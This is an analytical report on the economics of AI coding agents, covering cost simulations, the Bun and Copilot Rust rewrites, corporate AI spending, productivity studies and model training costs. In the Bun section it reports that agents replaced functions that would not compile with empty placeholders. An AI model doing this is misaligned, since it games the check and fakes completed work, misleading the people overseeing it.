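Herbold based three levels of agent on Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5, and used their failure rates on SWE-bench Verified to estimate how often they introduce bugs. A fourth, pessimistic level has the weakest agent's ability at ten times the strongest agent's price. The next table compares the best mixed teams with the best all-human teams. A ratio of 2 means the all-human team costs twice as much.

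| Agents | Bugs per feature | Tokens per feature | Median cost ratio | Scenarios where agents save money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.20 | $2.28 | 1.11 | 55.6% |
| Medium | 0.05 | $3.80 | 3.35 | 87.7% |
| Strong | 0.03 | $7.60 | 6.13 | 98.8% |
| Pessimistic | 0.20 | $76.00 | 0.93 | 44.4% |

The pessimistic agents cost 33 times as much per feature as the weak ones, but the median ratio only falls from 1.11 to 0.93. Moving from weak to strong agents more than triples the token price and improves the ratio more than fivefold. Agents also help more when there is more to build, with a median ratio of 1.12 for projects with three new features a week and 8.65 for those with 75.

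The best teams spent more on developers than on agents in 65% of scenarios. For every dollar they spent on developers, they spent a median of 32 cents on agents, less than the 50 cents that Jensen Huang's remark implies. On teams with medium or strong agents, developers spent 88% to 90% of their coding time fixing bugs, while the agents built features and looked for faults.

These results depend on what a bug costs. For a simple web application, Herbold assumes $100 for a minor bug that reaches customers, $25,000 for a major one and $48,000 for a security flaw. For a large company's system, the figures are $150, $300,000 and $1 million. With Herbold's mix of bugs (49% minor, 44% major and 7% security), the average bug that reaches customers costs about $14,400 in the web application and $202,000 in the large company's system.

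With those numbers, if one accepted task in a hundred lets a bug through to customers, the expected damage adds $144 to the cost of the $161 task in the web application and about $2,000 in the company system. Manual work carries the same kind of risk, so the comparison depends on whether the agent's work lets through more bugs or fewer. In the company system, where each percentage point adds about $2,000 per task, a small difference would outweigh everything else in the formula.

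Herbold's bug costs are probably too high for many firms. The figure for a major bug is the cost of an hour of downtime, but the 44% share comes from projects that label all sorts of faults "major", many of which would never take a system down. With lower bug costs, spending so heavily on audits and reviews would be less worthwhile in the simulation.

Some of the other assumptions favour agents, and others favour people. Herbold calls the estimates of agents' abilities and costs optimistic, since benchmark scores tend to overstate models' abilities and the fixed token prices leave out repeated attempts. The simulation also gives a reviewing agent that misses a bug a fresh chance to find it later, although a real agent might miss it again for the same reason. It favours people by assuming that all-human teams never slow down as their code becomes messier. The simulation is most useful for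 finding which assumptions change the answer, and Herbold says it still needs checking against data from real projects.

### Two real rewrites

In 2026, engineers used AI agents to translate two large programs into Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. Both projects have published AI costs, so they are a useful test of the method.

Bun is a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how its creator used Claude to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, in order to stop a steady stream of crashes and memory leaks. Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, tried them on three files, and then ran up to 64 copies of the model at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the translation and at least two others looked for mistakes. The first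 full version produced about 16,000 compiler errors, which the copies worked through in groups.

The agents finished in 11 days. Sumner spent most of that time watching their output and changing their instructions when something went wrong. At one point, the agents were replacing functions that wouldn't compile with empty placeholders.

Willison (2026) quotes 5.9 billion tokens of uncached input, 72 billion of cache reads and 690 million of output, worth about $165,000 at list price. That total matches prices of $10 per million tokens for uncached input, $1 for cache reads and $50 for output. Cache reads were the largest part, at $72,000. The same usage would cost about $89,000 at the December 2026 prices of Claude Fable 5.2, mainly because cache reads are 80% cheaper.

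The other program runs GitHub's Copilot coding agent. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes porting it to 800,000 lines of Rust. GitHub replaced the old code gradually over about 14.5 weeks and kept releasing new versions throughout, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) notes that headlines credited the port to one engineer and $120,000 of tokens.

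The table includes one engineer's time at $110 an hour, assuming 12-hour days for Bun and 40-hour weeks for Copilot. The estimates without AI assume three people for Sumner's "small team" over a year, and five people over one to two years for GitHub.

| | Bun | Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | $165,000 | $120,000 |
| One engineer's time | $14,500 | $63,800 |
| Tokens and one engineer | $179,500 | $183,800 |
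| Estimated cost by hand | $605,000 | $1.0 million to $2.0 million |

The token figures already include failed attempts, so there is no need to divide the cost by an acceptance rate. On these numbers, the agents were three to eleven times cheaper. But the table leaves out colleagues' time, later repairs, and the human review that InfoQ says was part of the Copilot port.

Closely reviewing all 800,000 lines of the Copilot port could have cost around three times the token bill. An older study that Herbold cites found that people need 60 to 90 minutes to review 200 to 400 lines of code. At that pace, the review would take 3,000 to 4,000 hours and cost $330,000 to $440,000. GitHub's reviewers probably read much less closely, since the port went through in 128 pull requests averaging more than 6,000 lines each.

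Sumner avoided most of this cost because Bun already had a test suite with about a million checks. The tests were written in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the new version. Two days after the first full test run, failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Building that suite took years, and its cost is now sunk. A firm without such a suite would have to write the tests first or pay people to check the translation.

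Translating a working program also suits agents unusually well, because the old code specifies exactly what the new code should do. Most new features start with a vague request and have no existing tests, so these ratios are a poor guide to everyday development. The cost of repairs is also not yet known. Sumner plans to rework the translated code gradually to make better use of Rust's protections, which will take more engineering time.

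Both rewrites also took place inside companies that build models, so the list prices may not reflect what the companies themselves paid.

### Projects nobody would have staffed

The Bun team was never going to spend the $605,000, so the difference of about $425,000 between that and $179,500 isn't money it saved. Sumner writes that a rewrite by hand would have meant a year without bug fixes or new features, which was "not a realistic option". The team had planned to keep the Zig code and enforce stricter rules for writing it. Toub similarly says that GitHub's rewrite "wasn't affordable before agents".

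At list prices, the Bun rewrite cost about $180,000 more than what would otherwise have happened. Whether it was worthwhile depends on its benefits over the stricter rules, such as fewer crashes for users and less time spent chasing memory errors. At $110 an hour, the rewrite would pay for itself if it spared the team about 1,630 hours of chasing memory errors, or nearly 11 months of one engineer's time. Any benefit to users would reduce the hours needed.

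The price of the manual version still puts a rough upper limit on the team's gain. If the team would have turned down the rewrite at $605,000, it presumably valued the result at less than that, so its gain from getting it for $179,500 was less than $425,500. The gain could be anywhere below that limit, and it is negative if the rewrite is worth less than $179,500.

The same problem affects any firm that calculates savings from the hours its agents' work would have taken a person. Suppose an agent builds 50 small internal tools in a year for $161 each, and each would have taken an engineer four hours. The firm could report savings of nearly $14,000. But if it would have built only ten of them by hand, it spent $8,050 to avoid $4,400 of engineering time, and its costs rose by $3,650. The other 40 tools might well be worth having, but the firm has to judge that by how people use them.

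## What companies spend on AI per engineer and what they get

Most American firms spend very little on AI, while a small group spends thousands of dollars a month per employee. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment to more than 70,000 US businesses, tracks AI spending through its customers' payments. The June 2026 figures in the table come from Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, and the October figures come from *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* by Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian (2026).

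| AI spending per employee per month | June | October |
|---|---|---|
| Median firm | $11.38 | $16.32 |
| Top 10% of firms | $611 | $801 |
| Top 1% of firms | $7,449 | $10,200 |

The figure for the top 1% is less stable than it looks in the table. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, put it at about $7,200 after a cut of nearly 10% in August, so it must have risen by more than 40% in the next two months. Total AI spending on Ramp grew by only 1.65% in October. The top 1% is probably around 700 firms, and part of the jump could come from firms entering or leaving the group.

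Ramp's total also includes AI spending beyond tools for engineers. According to TechInformed, it covers subscriptions, coding agents, tokens that a firm's own software uses, and rented computing for AI. If a start-up sells a chatbot, for example, the total would include the tokens it pays for when customers ask questions. Kharazian describes the top 1% as largely venture-backed firms in technology, finance and technical services, so some of their spending probably goes on running their products.

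### Employees or engineers

Ramp divides a firm's spending by all of its employees, including salespeople and accountants. In *When AI Costs More Than the Engineer*, the investor Tunguz (2026) restated the June figure for the top 1% as $89,000 a year per engineer, or 40% of Tunguz's $224,000 estimate for the cost of a senior engineer. Actual spending per engineer could be much higher, because engineers use more AI than most of their colleagues.

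Engineering teams account for 72% of the AI spending that Kharazian could assign to a department. At a firm with 100 employees that spends $10,200 a month per employee on AI, that share would come to about $110,000 a year per engineer if 80 employees are engineers, and $220,000 if only 40 are. The higher figure exceeds the $201,700 an average American developer costs. The Ramp figures therefore can't show whether the heaviest spenders pay more for AI than for engineers, especially since some of the engineering teams' AI spending may go toward running the firm's products.

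Ramp concluded in June that even the top 1% of firms spent less on AI per employee than half a typical engineer's salary. That is true only if the engineer earns more than about $179,000. The June spending figure was 67% of the median American developer's pay of $133,100, and the October figure was 92%.

For *The Tokenpocalypse Is Here*, Cox (2026) obtained a recording of an internal meeting at the consulting company Accenture, in which its agentic AI strategy lead said that non-engineers were driving much of the token use. One cause was converting PDFs into slides. Dividing such a firm's whole AI bill by its number of engineers would overstate what each engineer uses.

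### Why an average hides the heaviest users

Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI*, asked American executives in March 2026 what their firms would spend on AI that year, including software, hardware, training and IT support. The mean was $3,108 per employee. Capping answers at the 99th percentile lowered the mean by a third, to $2,068. More than half of the firms expected to spend $200 or less per employee. Ramp's October median comes to $196 a year, so two quite different methods give similar estimates for the typical firm.

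Usage is just as uneven within a company. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) measured how many tokens 404 engineers used at JetBrains, which makes programming tools. Over five weeks, a heavy user (at the 90th percentile) used 71 times as many tokens as a light user (at the 10th), and the heaviest third of users accounted for 79% of the total. At another company, one employee spent more than $150,000 on AI in a month, according to Landymore (2026) in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*.

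Suppose 90 of a firm's 100 engineers each use $100 of tokens a month, nine use $1,000 and one uses $20,000. The firm spends $38,000 a month, or $380 per engineer, nearly four times what the typical engineer uses. One person accounts for more than half of the bill. A limit of $1,500 a month per engineer would cut the bill almost in half, though a manager who saw only the average might assume it would make no difference.

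### Uber's cap and later cuts

Uber set a $1,500 limit after spending its annual AI budget in four months. Outlook Business' *Uber Caps AI Tool Usage After Exhausting Yearly Budget* reports that 95% of Uber's engineers use tools such as Claude Code and Cursor, and that agents write about 10% of the company's code.

Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) reports that the $1,500 monthly cap applies to each coding tool separately, so an employee who reaches the limit on one tool can keep working with another. Landymore instead describes it as a cap per employee. Willison calculates that an engineer with two tools could spend up to $36,000 a year, about 11% of the $330,000 median pay package of an Uber engineer in the United States. Most engineers presumably spend less.

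Other large companies have also cut back. *AI Spending Cuts Hit Apple and Big Tech Engineers* (Blake, 2026) reports that in October Apple reduced the allowance for some of its engineers from $300 a day to $200. Over 250 working days, the new limit comes to $50,000, which is still more than Uber's limit for two tools. Roytburg reports that Microsoft cancelled Claude Code subscriptions. 404 Media, which published Cox's story, later reported that Accenture had limited employees to $29 a month on Claude.

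AT&T began sending employees' requests to cheaper models when it could. Blake reports that this cut the cost of coding and other advanced tasks by up to 56%, with a 2% drop in quality.

Total AI spending on Ramp reached a new peak in October despite these limits, but firms are getting many more tokens per dollar. The average price Ramp's customers paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68 by early September, as model companies cut their prices and customers moved to cheaper models. Kharazian reports a further 21% fall in the month before the November update.

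### Half a salary in tokens

At an Nvidia conference in March 2026, Jensen Huang proposed giving every engineer at the company an annual token budget worth about half their base pay, in addition to their pay. He said this would let engineers "be amplified 10 times" (Angelo, 2026, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang thinks $1 trillion won’t be enough*).

Nvidia would benefit if other firms adopted Huang's ratio, because it sells the chips that run AI models and model companies would need far more of them. At the same conference, Huang forecast demand of at least $1 trillion through 2027. He gave no measurements to support the tenfold gain, though Nvidia's interest doesn't make the proposal wrong.

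Half the salary of an engineer paid $500,000 would buy $1,000 of tokens for each of 250 working days. At Claude Fable 5.2's list prices, $1,000 buys about 600 of the hypothetical 30-round sessions described earlier. No engineer could review that many in a day, so most of the work would have to go unsupervised or consist of agents checking one another.

Roytburg noted that the $7,200 a month spent by the top 1% of firms was about a third of Huang's $250,000 a year. The October figure, $10,200 a month, is nearly half. But Huang's rule is to spend half of an engineer's pay, which for the median American developer is about $5,500 a month. The top 1% of firms already spend more than that, even before adjusting for employees who aren't engineers. Firms in the top 10% spend far less, at $801 a month.

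### A company that doubled its pull requests

*No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) reports that business token use holds steady through the working week and falls sharply at weekends. Agents working mostly on their own would keep using tokens at weekends, so people probably still direct most of this use. For most firms, the AI bill therefore comes on top of engineers' pay, and they have to justify it by how much more those engineers produce.

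Early experiments produced conflicting results on whether AI tools saved time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites controlled experiments in which developers finished isolated tasks 21% to 56% faster with AI. But METR's randomised trial in 2025 found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI, although they thought it had made them faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, so the 19% figure is now mainly of historical interest, but the developers' mistaken belief is still a good reason to distrust self-reported savings.

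He and colleagues studied a company that sells customer-support software and has several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within 12 months. The company paid for Claude Code and, until February 2026, Cursor, with no limit on tokens. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

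He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly output before and after adopting AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose AI use hadn't changed. Comparing developers who used AI with those who didn't would have been misleading, because the early adopters had produced far more pull requests even before they started. The method removes stable differences between developers and trends that affected everyone, but it doesn't account for developers choosing when to start and how much to use the tools.

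The company did not reach its target until the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing as they used it more. In the researchers' strictest comparison, it reached about 1.5 times the earlier level. Gains were similar for engineers at all levels of seniority. The increase was mostly in newer code, with almost none in projects started before 2022.

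The added pull requests were larger than before and included proportionally more features and bug fixes, even though a pull-request target gives engineers a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. Longer working hours explained at most a fifth of the gain.

Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests, and more reviewers approved changes without comment. Automated review soon covered more pull requests than human review did. The share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed flat, as did the number of later fixes, so quality had not visibly fallen by April 2026. These measures would miss problems that take years to appear, such as code that nobody on the team understands.

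Agarwal and colleagues report that the company's AI spending rose at least 20-fold while pull requests rose 2.09-fold, so token cost per pull request rose at least 9.5-fold. Whether that was a bad bargain depends on how large the token bill was to begin with. Suppose a developer costs $16,800 a month and merges 10 pull requests, and that monthly token spending rises from $50 to $1,000. If pull requests rose 2.09-fold, the combined cost of the developer and tokens would fall from $1,685 to about $852 per pull request.

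| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per month | 10 | 20.9 |
| Tokens per pull request | $5 | $48 |
| Tokens and developer per pull request | $1,685 | $852 |

The total cost per pull request falls by half because the developer's pay is spread over twice as many pull requests. If AI caused only the 1.5-fold increase, the cost would be about $1,190, still 30% lower than before. With the full 2.09-fold increase, the cost would have risen only if the firm's AI spending per developer had started above about $1,000 a month and ended above $20,000.

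He and his colleagues think the company is unusually well suited to AI and treat its results as an upper bound on what other firms can expect. A firm with mostly old code might spend about as much on tokens and gain much less.

### From code to releases

A merged pull request is still an intermediate product. In the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers to see how much of the extra code became released software. They combined public activity with Microsoft's internal data on who used which tools.

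By 2026, many developers who appeared not to use AI were probably using it privately, so they would have made a poor comparison group. Demirer and colleagues instead matched each new AI user with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. They studied three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that work under a developer's supervision; and agents that work alone and return a finished change. The table shows developers' output after adopting all three, as a multiple of what it would have been without them.

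| Stage | Output with AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

The number of lines of code increased 17-fold, but the number of releases increased by less than a third. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the later stages, where people still have to review the code, decide whether it belongs in the product and prepare the release. AI had sped up that work less than it had sped up writing code.

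Their model describes how much of a gain at one stage reaches the next. If output at the earlier stage grows by a factor *A* and human effort at the next stage stays the same, output there grows by a factor of:

[*θ* × *A*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

*θ* measures how much the next stage depends on the earlier one. If *θ* is 0.5, a 1% increase in pull requests would raise releases by about 0.5%. *σ* measures how easily extra code can substitute for human work at the next stage. Demirer and colleagues estimate *σ* at 0.25, which means extra code is a very poor substitute and *ρ* is −3.

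With *θ* at 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, doubling the number of pull requests raises releases by 21%, and increasing it tenfold raises releases by 26%. Beyond that, more code from agents adds almost nothing because reviewers are the bottleneck. The formula does not account for a firm's ability to relieve this bottleneck by moving engineers from writing code to reviewing it.

The number of releases may understate the gain because releases vary in size. A team that still ships once a month might put twice as many features into each release. Demirer and colleagues also looked at new apps on Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps had risen overall, but their total use in the first three months after launch hadn't increased on any of the four marketplaces. More of the new apps failed to attract even a modest audience.

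That is discouraging for anyone who expected AI to produce a lot of useful consumer software. It is weaker evidence about what companies get for their money, because the study doesn't cover most software that firms build for internal use or sell to other businesses. For example, a payroll team benefits from automating a tedious report, but that benefit doesn't appear in app store data.

### What an engineer's token spending measures

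Many managers can see an engineer's token use more easily than the value of the engineer's work. In the JetBrains study, Agarwal and colleagues tested whether token use could serve as a measure of that value by comparing each engineer's weekly tokens with their weekly commits from June 29 to August 2, 2026. JetBrains had set no target for token use.

Token use and commits were only loosely related. An engineer who made twice as many commits as usual used about 20% more tokens, and one who used twice as many tokens as usual made about 10% more commits. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, those at the 90th percentile of token use used 39 to 240 times as many tokens as those at the 10th. Most of the variation came from lasting differences between engineers, which their roles and teams did little to explain.

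Commits are a crude measure of a week's work, which could make the relationship between work and token use look weaker than it is. Agarwal and colleagues tried to correct for this by using lines changed as a second measure. Even then, doubling the work was associated with only about 40% more tokens.

Some of the remaining tokens went to work that never became a commit. In a separate survey of JetBrains employees, technical staff had used coding agents for something other than coding in 89% of their evaluations, most often data analysis, brainstorming or research. By the study's estimates, up to two-fifths of token use didn't vary with an engineer's weekly commits. That share could include both a prototype that helped the team avoid a bad design and hours in which agents made no progress, and token counts don't show the difference.

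The survey's answers about time were much more favourable. Respondents said the agents had saved time in 91% of evaluations, with a median saving of 10 hours in the past week. These are self-reports, like those of the developers in METR's trial, and they leave out time lost by colleagues. Of the respondents who answered a separate question, 55% had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, which took them an average of 1.6 hours a week.

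The link between tokens and commits allows a rough test of Huang's proposal. Raising an engineer's token budget from a quarter of their pay to half, the level he proposes, costs another quarter of their pay. If the firm values the engineer's output at what it pays them, output has to rise by at least 25% to cover that cost. At JetBrains, doubling token use was associated with about 10% more commits, with an uncertainty range of 2% to 25%. The proposal would break even only at the top of that range.

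If an ordinary developer costs $16,800 a month and doubling token use adds 10% to output, doubling is worthwhile only if current token spending is below about $1,700 a month. Across the range of output gains from 2% to 25%, that threshold varies from about $340 to $4,200. This calculation assumes that the correlation between token use and output is causal and that commits reflect value, so it is too rough to set a budget. It still shows why a firm could reasonably pay for moderate AI use but refuse to pay for ten times as much.

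### When companies reward spending

Token spending shows a company how much its engineers use agents, but an engineer who spends $2,000 has not necessarily done more than one who spends $200. This matters more when companies reward spending, because engineers can increase it without doing any more work. They can choose the most expensive model for trivial jobs or let an agent keep retrying a hopeless one. They can also continue a long session instead of starting a new one, since doubling a session's length more than triples its token input, as shown earlier.

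Several companies nevertheless encouraged high spending. Salesforce set minimum monthly spending targets, and Amazon ranked employees by token use on a leaderboard. A Meta employee built a similar leaderboard, and according to Landymore, Meta also counted AI use in performance reviews. Reports soon emerged that employees were inflating their numbers, though Agarwal and colleagues caution that this evidence is anecdotal. Both leaderboards are now gone. Meta told engineers that it wouldn't use token counts to judge their impact, and Amazon called token use a "deeply flawed" measure of how well teams use AI.

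Token use is a weak measure of output even when companies don't reward it. The relationship between the two was weak at JetBrains, where nobody had a target to meet. Uber's chief operating officer similarly said that, in the company's own data, the link between token spending and shipped features "is not there yet".

Engineers can inflate commits and pull requests too, but a reviewer still has to approve each pull request. That check weakens when reviewers are overloaded, as suggested by the rise in approvals without comment at the company He and colleagues studied.

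Some analytics companies divide token costs by merged pull requests and present the result as a return on investment. This ratio makes engineers look more efficient in a busy week, even if they use the agent in the same way. At JetBrains, engineers used only 1.2 times their usual tokens in a week with twice their usual commits, so tokens per commit fell by 40%. When a new model arrived, engineers who used it needed about 45% more tokens for the same number of commits, which made them look less efficient.

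A spending cap may remove some of the more productive spending along with the waste, because it falls mainly on the heaviest users. At JetBrains, 36% of token use among the heaviest third of users didn't vary with their commits, compared with just over half for everyone else. Agarwal and colleagues suggest reducing the cost of each request first, for example by using cheaper models for routine work.

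OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, has said she would like to charge business customers only for completed work instead of for tokens. That would shift the cost of failed attempts to OpenAI. The customer would still have to decide what counts as completed, which is the same problem as defining an accepted task.

### Cost per pull request and cost per release

Whether a firm looks more efficient can depend on how it measures output. Demirer and colleagues found that agents working under a developer's supervision increased pull requests by 65% but releases by only 20%. If a firm saw those gains and its total costs rose by between 20% and 65%, it would pay less per pull request but more per release.

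Suppose a firm's ten engineers each cost $16,800 a month, and together they merge 200 pull requests and make 10 releases. If the firm adopts agents and gets the study's average gains, it merges 330 pull requests and makes 12 releases.

| AI spending per engineer per month | Cost per pull request | Cost per release |
|---|---|---|
| None | $840 | $16,800 |
| $500 | $524 | $14,417 |
| $5,000 | $661 | $18,167 |
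| $12,000 | $873 | $24,000 |

When a company spends $5,000 a month per engineer on AI, each pull request costs 21% less but each release costs 8% more, so whether AI appears to save money depends on which cost is measured. The two costs move in opposite directions whenever AI spending is between about $3,400 and $10,900 a month per engineer. Below that range both costs fall, and above it both rise.

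The cost per release is usually closer to what the firm cares about, since customers can't use a pull request until the firm releases it. But this figure would be misleading if each release now contained more features, because $18,167 might then be a good price.

The table also assumes the same gains at every level of spending, which is unlikely. Uber's limit of $3,000 a month for two tools is just below the range where the measures disagree. Ramp's median firm is far below that range at $16 per employee, but a firm that spends so little probably won't get 65% more pull requests.

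## What it costs to develop a model

A company such as OpenAI has to develop a model before it can sell AI by the seat or by the token. Published figures for the cost of development vary with how much of the work they include. The table shows this for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, using estimates from *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024).

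| What the figure includes | GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| The final training run | $40 million |
| Plus refinement, experiments and failed runs (hardware only) | $90 million |
| Plus research staff and electricity | $140 million to $190 million |
| Plus the development of GPT-3, an earlier model | $145 million to $200 million |
| Plus data bought from others | No estimate |

Cottier and colleagues looked closely at four models and found that hardware made up 47% to 65% of the cost of developing them. The third and fourth rows apply those shares to GPT-4 and GPT-3. People use "training cost" for almost any of these figures, so two writers can give costs for the same model that differ by a factor of five without either being wrong.

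### Pricing the final run

A builder that buys $400 million of hardware for a 90-day training run still owns it when the run ends. Charging the whole purchase to one model would overstate that model's cost. Cottier and colleagues instead charge the run for the value the hardware loses during those 90 days, plus electricity:

cost of the run ≈ hardware value at the start × depreciation rate × length of the run + energy

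They assume that old chips lose value as fast as new ones improve in computing power per dollar. That gives a depreciation rate of 0.32 a year, which means a chip loses about 28% of its value over 12 months.

Suppose the $400 million buys a new cluster of 10,000 chips. The hardware cost of the run is $400 million × 0.32 × 90/365, or about $32 million. If each chip draws a kilowatt, including cooling, and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, energy adds $1.7 million. Renting the same chips for 90 days at $2 to $3 an hour would cost $43 million to $65 million.

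The $400 million figure is relevant to who can afford to enter the business. The $34 million figure is a better measure of what a model costs, provided the builder has other work for the chips afterwards. GPT-4's hardware cost about $800 million to buy, 20 times the $40 million in the table.

Cottier and colleagues checked their method against cloud rental prices, which gave costs about twice as high on average. They trust their own lower figures more, because large developers usually own their chips or rent them at private rates. For models trained on GPUs, the chips most developers use, individual estimates are accurate only to within a factor of three or four, so GPT-4's final run could have cost from $10 million to $160 million. The method also leaves out the cost of the data centre building and its staff.

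The growth rate is more reliable than any single estimate. Cottier and colleagues studied 45 models that were each among the ten most compute-intensive at release. The cost of the final training run grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1), or 2.6 when estimated from cloud prices. On average, AI chips made up 44% of the cost, the rest of the servers 29%, the network connecting them 17% and energy 9%. If growth continued at that rate, the largest run would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

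Epoch AI, the research group where Cottier works, estimated the cost of training GPT-4.5, which came out about two years after GPT-4. It assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia chips ran for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $390 million, and the extremes give $130 million and $1.2 billion. Extrapolating the historical trend gives around $540 million at cloud prices, which is within that range.

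According to Epoch AI, GPT-5's final training run used less computing than GPT-4.5's, but its development probably used more in total, including experiments. Someone who looked only at the final runs would have concluded that OpenAI's development costs were falling.

### Refinement and experiments

Outsiders often don't know how many chips a builder used or for how long. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, start instead from the number of arithmetic operations in the run:

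cost = operations / (chip's peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Epoch AI's low estimate for training GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, is 10^25 operations. Chips with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, running at 25% of that peak (their utilisation), would take 11 million chip-hours, which cost about $22 million at $2 per chip-hour. Denain and Wu allow for utilisation of 15% to 35% and prices of $1.50 to $3. Across those ranges, the same run could cost from $12 million to $56 million.

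OpenAI refined GPT-4o and its smaller version into its first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI assumed that this refinement took 1% to 30% as much computing as the original training, which would add $0.2 million to $7 million to the cost of a $22 million training run.

The true cost could be higher, because much of this refinement is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training rewards the successful attempts. The chips spend much of that time generating text, which uses them less efficiently. Denain and Wu put utilisation for this work at 5% to 20% in the body of their article but at 1% to 10% in the appendix, so the figure is uncertain.

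Experiments cost far more than refinement. Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on research and development (R&D) computing with the estimated cost of the final runs, including refinement, for the models those companies released.

| Company | Period | R&D computing | Final runs | Final runs' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $480 million | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | $32 million | 22.6% |
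| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | $27 million | 12.3% |

The companies spent the rest on experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research and models they never released. MiniMax's share is higher mainly because of one family of video models. Without them, its share would be at least 12.2%, close to Z.ai's.

Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's R&D computing costs depends on an assumption about accounting. Press reports based on investor documents gave $3 billion for training computing and $1 billion for research computing, but OpenAI had spread the research cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the $1 billion, for a total of $5 billion. If OpenAI used three years, the total would be $6 billion, and the final training runs would account for 8% of it. The documents dated from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter of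 that year were projections.

These are shares of cost. The final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation, because chips sit idle more during experiments, while researchers fix errors or wait for the next job.

The newer estimates seem to conflict with the older ones. Cottier and colleagues assumed that the total computing used to develop a model is 1.2 to 4 times that of its final run. Denain and Wu's shares imply that the companies spent 4 to 10 times as much on R&D computing as on final runs. At a ratio of ten, the computing for GPT-4 would have cost $400 million instead of about $90 million.

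Part of the gap comes from what each study counts. Cottier and colleagues set out to count the experiments that led to a particular model, while a company's annual R&D budget also pays for research that may help a model two years later, or none at all. The higher ratio is better for estimating what it costs to keep building models. It is probably too high for a single model, but nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

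### Staff, data and earlier models

Research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the development cost of the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined. Much of their pay was in company shares, and without those shares, staff accounted for between about a fifth and a third of the cost. The 49% was for Google's Gemini Ultra and is probably unusual. Google makes its own chips, which kept the hardware cost low, and the Gemini paper listed 941 contributors, many of whom may have done very little.

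Staff cost less relative to computing at the two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. In the periods Epoch AI examined in 2025, MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and $142 million on R&D computing, and Z.ai spent $72 million and $183 million. The staff figures cover all employees, including those not involved in research.

The cost of data is harder to find. When a builder uses one model to write training text for another, the cost is already included in its R&D computing costs. Payments for licensed text, or to people who write and grade examples, are extra, and Cottier and colleagues leave them out. At MiniMax, these payments could be part of the $86 million spent on things other than staff and computing, which also includes marketing.

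The broadest measure of development cost includes the earlier models that a new one builds on. OpenAI could refine GPT-4o for a few million dollars because it had already paid to train the model. A rival starting from nothing would have had to pay for both the training and the refinement.

The earlier model can also belong to another company. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. MiniMax's accounts don't include what Anthropic spent to develop Claude. Companies that follow the leaders in this way should need fewer experiments, so final training runs should take up a larger share of their R&D computing. MiniMax fits that prediction if its video models are included, but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle whether it holds.

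### What company accounts show

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026 in a prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, and added third-quarter results in November. The table uses figures from that filing as reported in Sacra's *Anthropic* and Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). OpenAI's accounts are less official. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the writer Ed Zitron reported on OpenAI's audited statements for 2025 and the Financial Times verified them.

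| | Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI, all of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.96 billion | $13.07 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure | $9.86 billion | about $17 billion (inferred) |
| Total operating costs | $17.5 billion | $34 billion |
| Operating loss | $0.57 billion | $20.92 billion |

The figure for OpenAI is inferred from testimony by its president, Greg Brockman. Epoch AI reports that he expected the company to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. That implies spending of about $17 billion in 2025, or about half of OpenAI's costs that year. Cape Fear Advisors found that close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing, which is consistent with the inferred figure.

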